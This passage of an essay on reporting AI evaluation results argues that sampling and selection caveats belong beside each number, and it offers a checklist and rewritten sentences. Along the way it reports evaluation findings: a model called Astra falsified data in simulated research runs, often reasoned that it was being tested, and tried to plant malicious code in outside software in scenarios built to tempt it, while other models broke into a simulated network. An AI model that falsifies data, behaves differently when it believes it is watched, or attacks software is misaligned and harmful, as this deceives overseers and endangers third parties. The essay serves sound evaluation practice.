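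The placement of the caveat matters too. Souly and colleagues repeat in their captions that the results come from the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most, so anyone who copies one of those charts with its caption also copies the selection rule. But in their abstract, they attribute the 26 of 50 and the 4 of 49 to "a subset of scenarios" without explaining how they chose the subset. The abstract of the Pali translation study has the same weakness. Metzger writes that checking the riskiest 10% of translations caught 81.6% of the major errors "in the LLM-adjudicated calibration set". That is accurate, but he does not mention in the abstract that this set over-represents risky translations, so the phrase is unlikely to make readers cautious.

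Most caveats guard against alarm, but some are needed because a result looks too reassuring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one included reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, and OpenAI printed this conclusion beside the results.

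Caveats do sometimes reach the public. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) has a section on what the results do not show. It mentions that no security staff were watching the network and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The article also notes that AISI spent much of its report on caveats, which probably made them hard to miss.

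Research on health news suggests that the wording of a source affects how journalists report it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the resulting news stories. When a release overstated what animal research implied for humans, 86% of the stories did so too, compared with 10% when it did not. The comparison is observational, and journalists may have exaggerated some findings whatever the release said. It also did not measure what readers remember. Still, it gives evaluators a good reason to state the condition under which a failure rate was measured in the same sentence as the rate.

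### What reporting standards ask for

Epidemiologists have had a common standard for reporting observational studies since 2007, when von Elm, Altman and colleagues published the STROBE statement, a 22-item checklist. For a case-control study, authors should explain how they found the cases, how they selected the controls and why they chose those cases and controls. They should report how many people were potentially eligible, how many they examined and how many they analysed. They should also discuss the likely direction and size of any bias and whether the results apply to other populations. Where relevant, they should consider converting relative risks into absolute ones, which in a case-control study requires outside information about the base rate.

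The closest equivalent for AI is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025. It sets out what developers should report about evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, including the test items, the grading and the model version. Those evaluations measure what a model can do if someone tries to get it to help. A report on how a model tends to behave also needs the information STROBE covers about where the cases came from and how many the evaluator passed over.

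### A checklist and two rewritten sentences

The table lists these requirements as a checklist, filled in for two examples. The first is a version of the invented sample in which 500 failures came from user reports. The second is AISI's revised test of Astra.

| What to state | Invented sample | AISI's test of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | One million conversations in a month | None sampled; the scenarios imitate difficult hacking tests |
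| Unit | A conversation | A test run of up to 200 turns |
| Selection rule | 500 reported failures and 500 random conversations that reviewers passed | 100 scenarios that a model wrote with guidance on what draws out attacks |
| Sampling probabilities | Unknown for failures, because some go unreported; about 0.05% for non-failures | None, because nobody drew the scenarios from a population |
| Grader | Human reviewers, with their error rates | Language models, with human checks |
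| What the data can estimate | The odds ratio for very long conversations, if users report failures equally often whatever the length | The attack rate in these scenarios and the effect of clearer instructions |
| What they cannot estimate | The share of all conversations that fail | The attack rate in real hacking tests or ordinary use |
| What would supply it | A graded representative sample, or the share of failures that users report | Replays or monitoring of a representative sample of real agent runs |

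A report seldom has room for all of this beside each number, but a sentence or two can carry the essentials. Suppose an evaluator with the invented sample writes:

> The model fails in 80% of very long conversations.

The 80% describes only the sample, and drawing more non-failures would have lowered it. A correct version would be:

> We compared 500 conversations that users reported as failures with 500 that reviewers found acceptable. The odds of failure were about six times as high in very long conversations (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 8.5). We chose the size of each group, so these figures do not show how often the model fails.

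For regime-based selection, a faulty sentence about AISI's result might read:

> GPT-6 Astra attacks outside software 29% of the time.

The correction restores the past tense and the conditions:

> GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software in 29% of runs in simulated hacking tests. The tests were designed to draw out such attacks, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. They do not measure how often this would happen in real use.

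A headline can include the most important condition, as in "GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software in 29% of simulations built to tempt it". AISI's own headline similarly ends with the words "in simulations".

If the evaluator of the invented model later grades a representative sample of 10,000 conversations and finds five failures, the last sentence of the first correction could instead give an overall failure rate of about 0.05% (confidence interval 0.02% to 0.12%) and a rate of roughly 0.2% for very long conversations.
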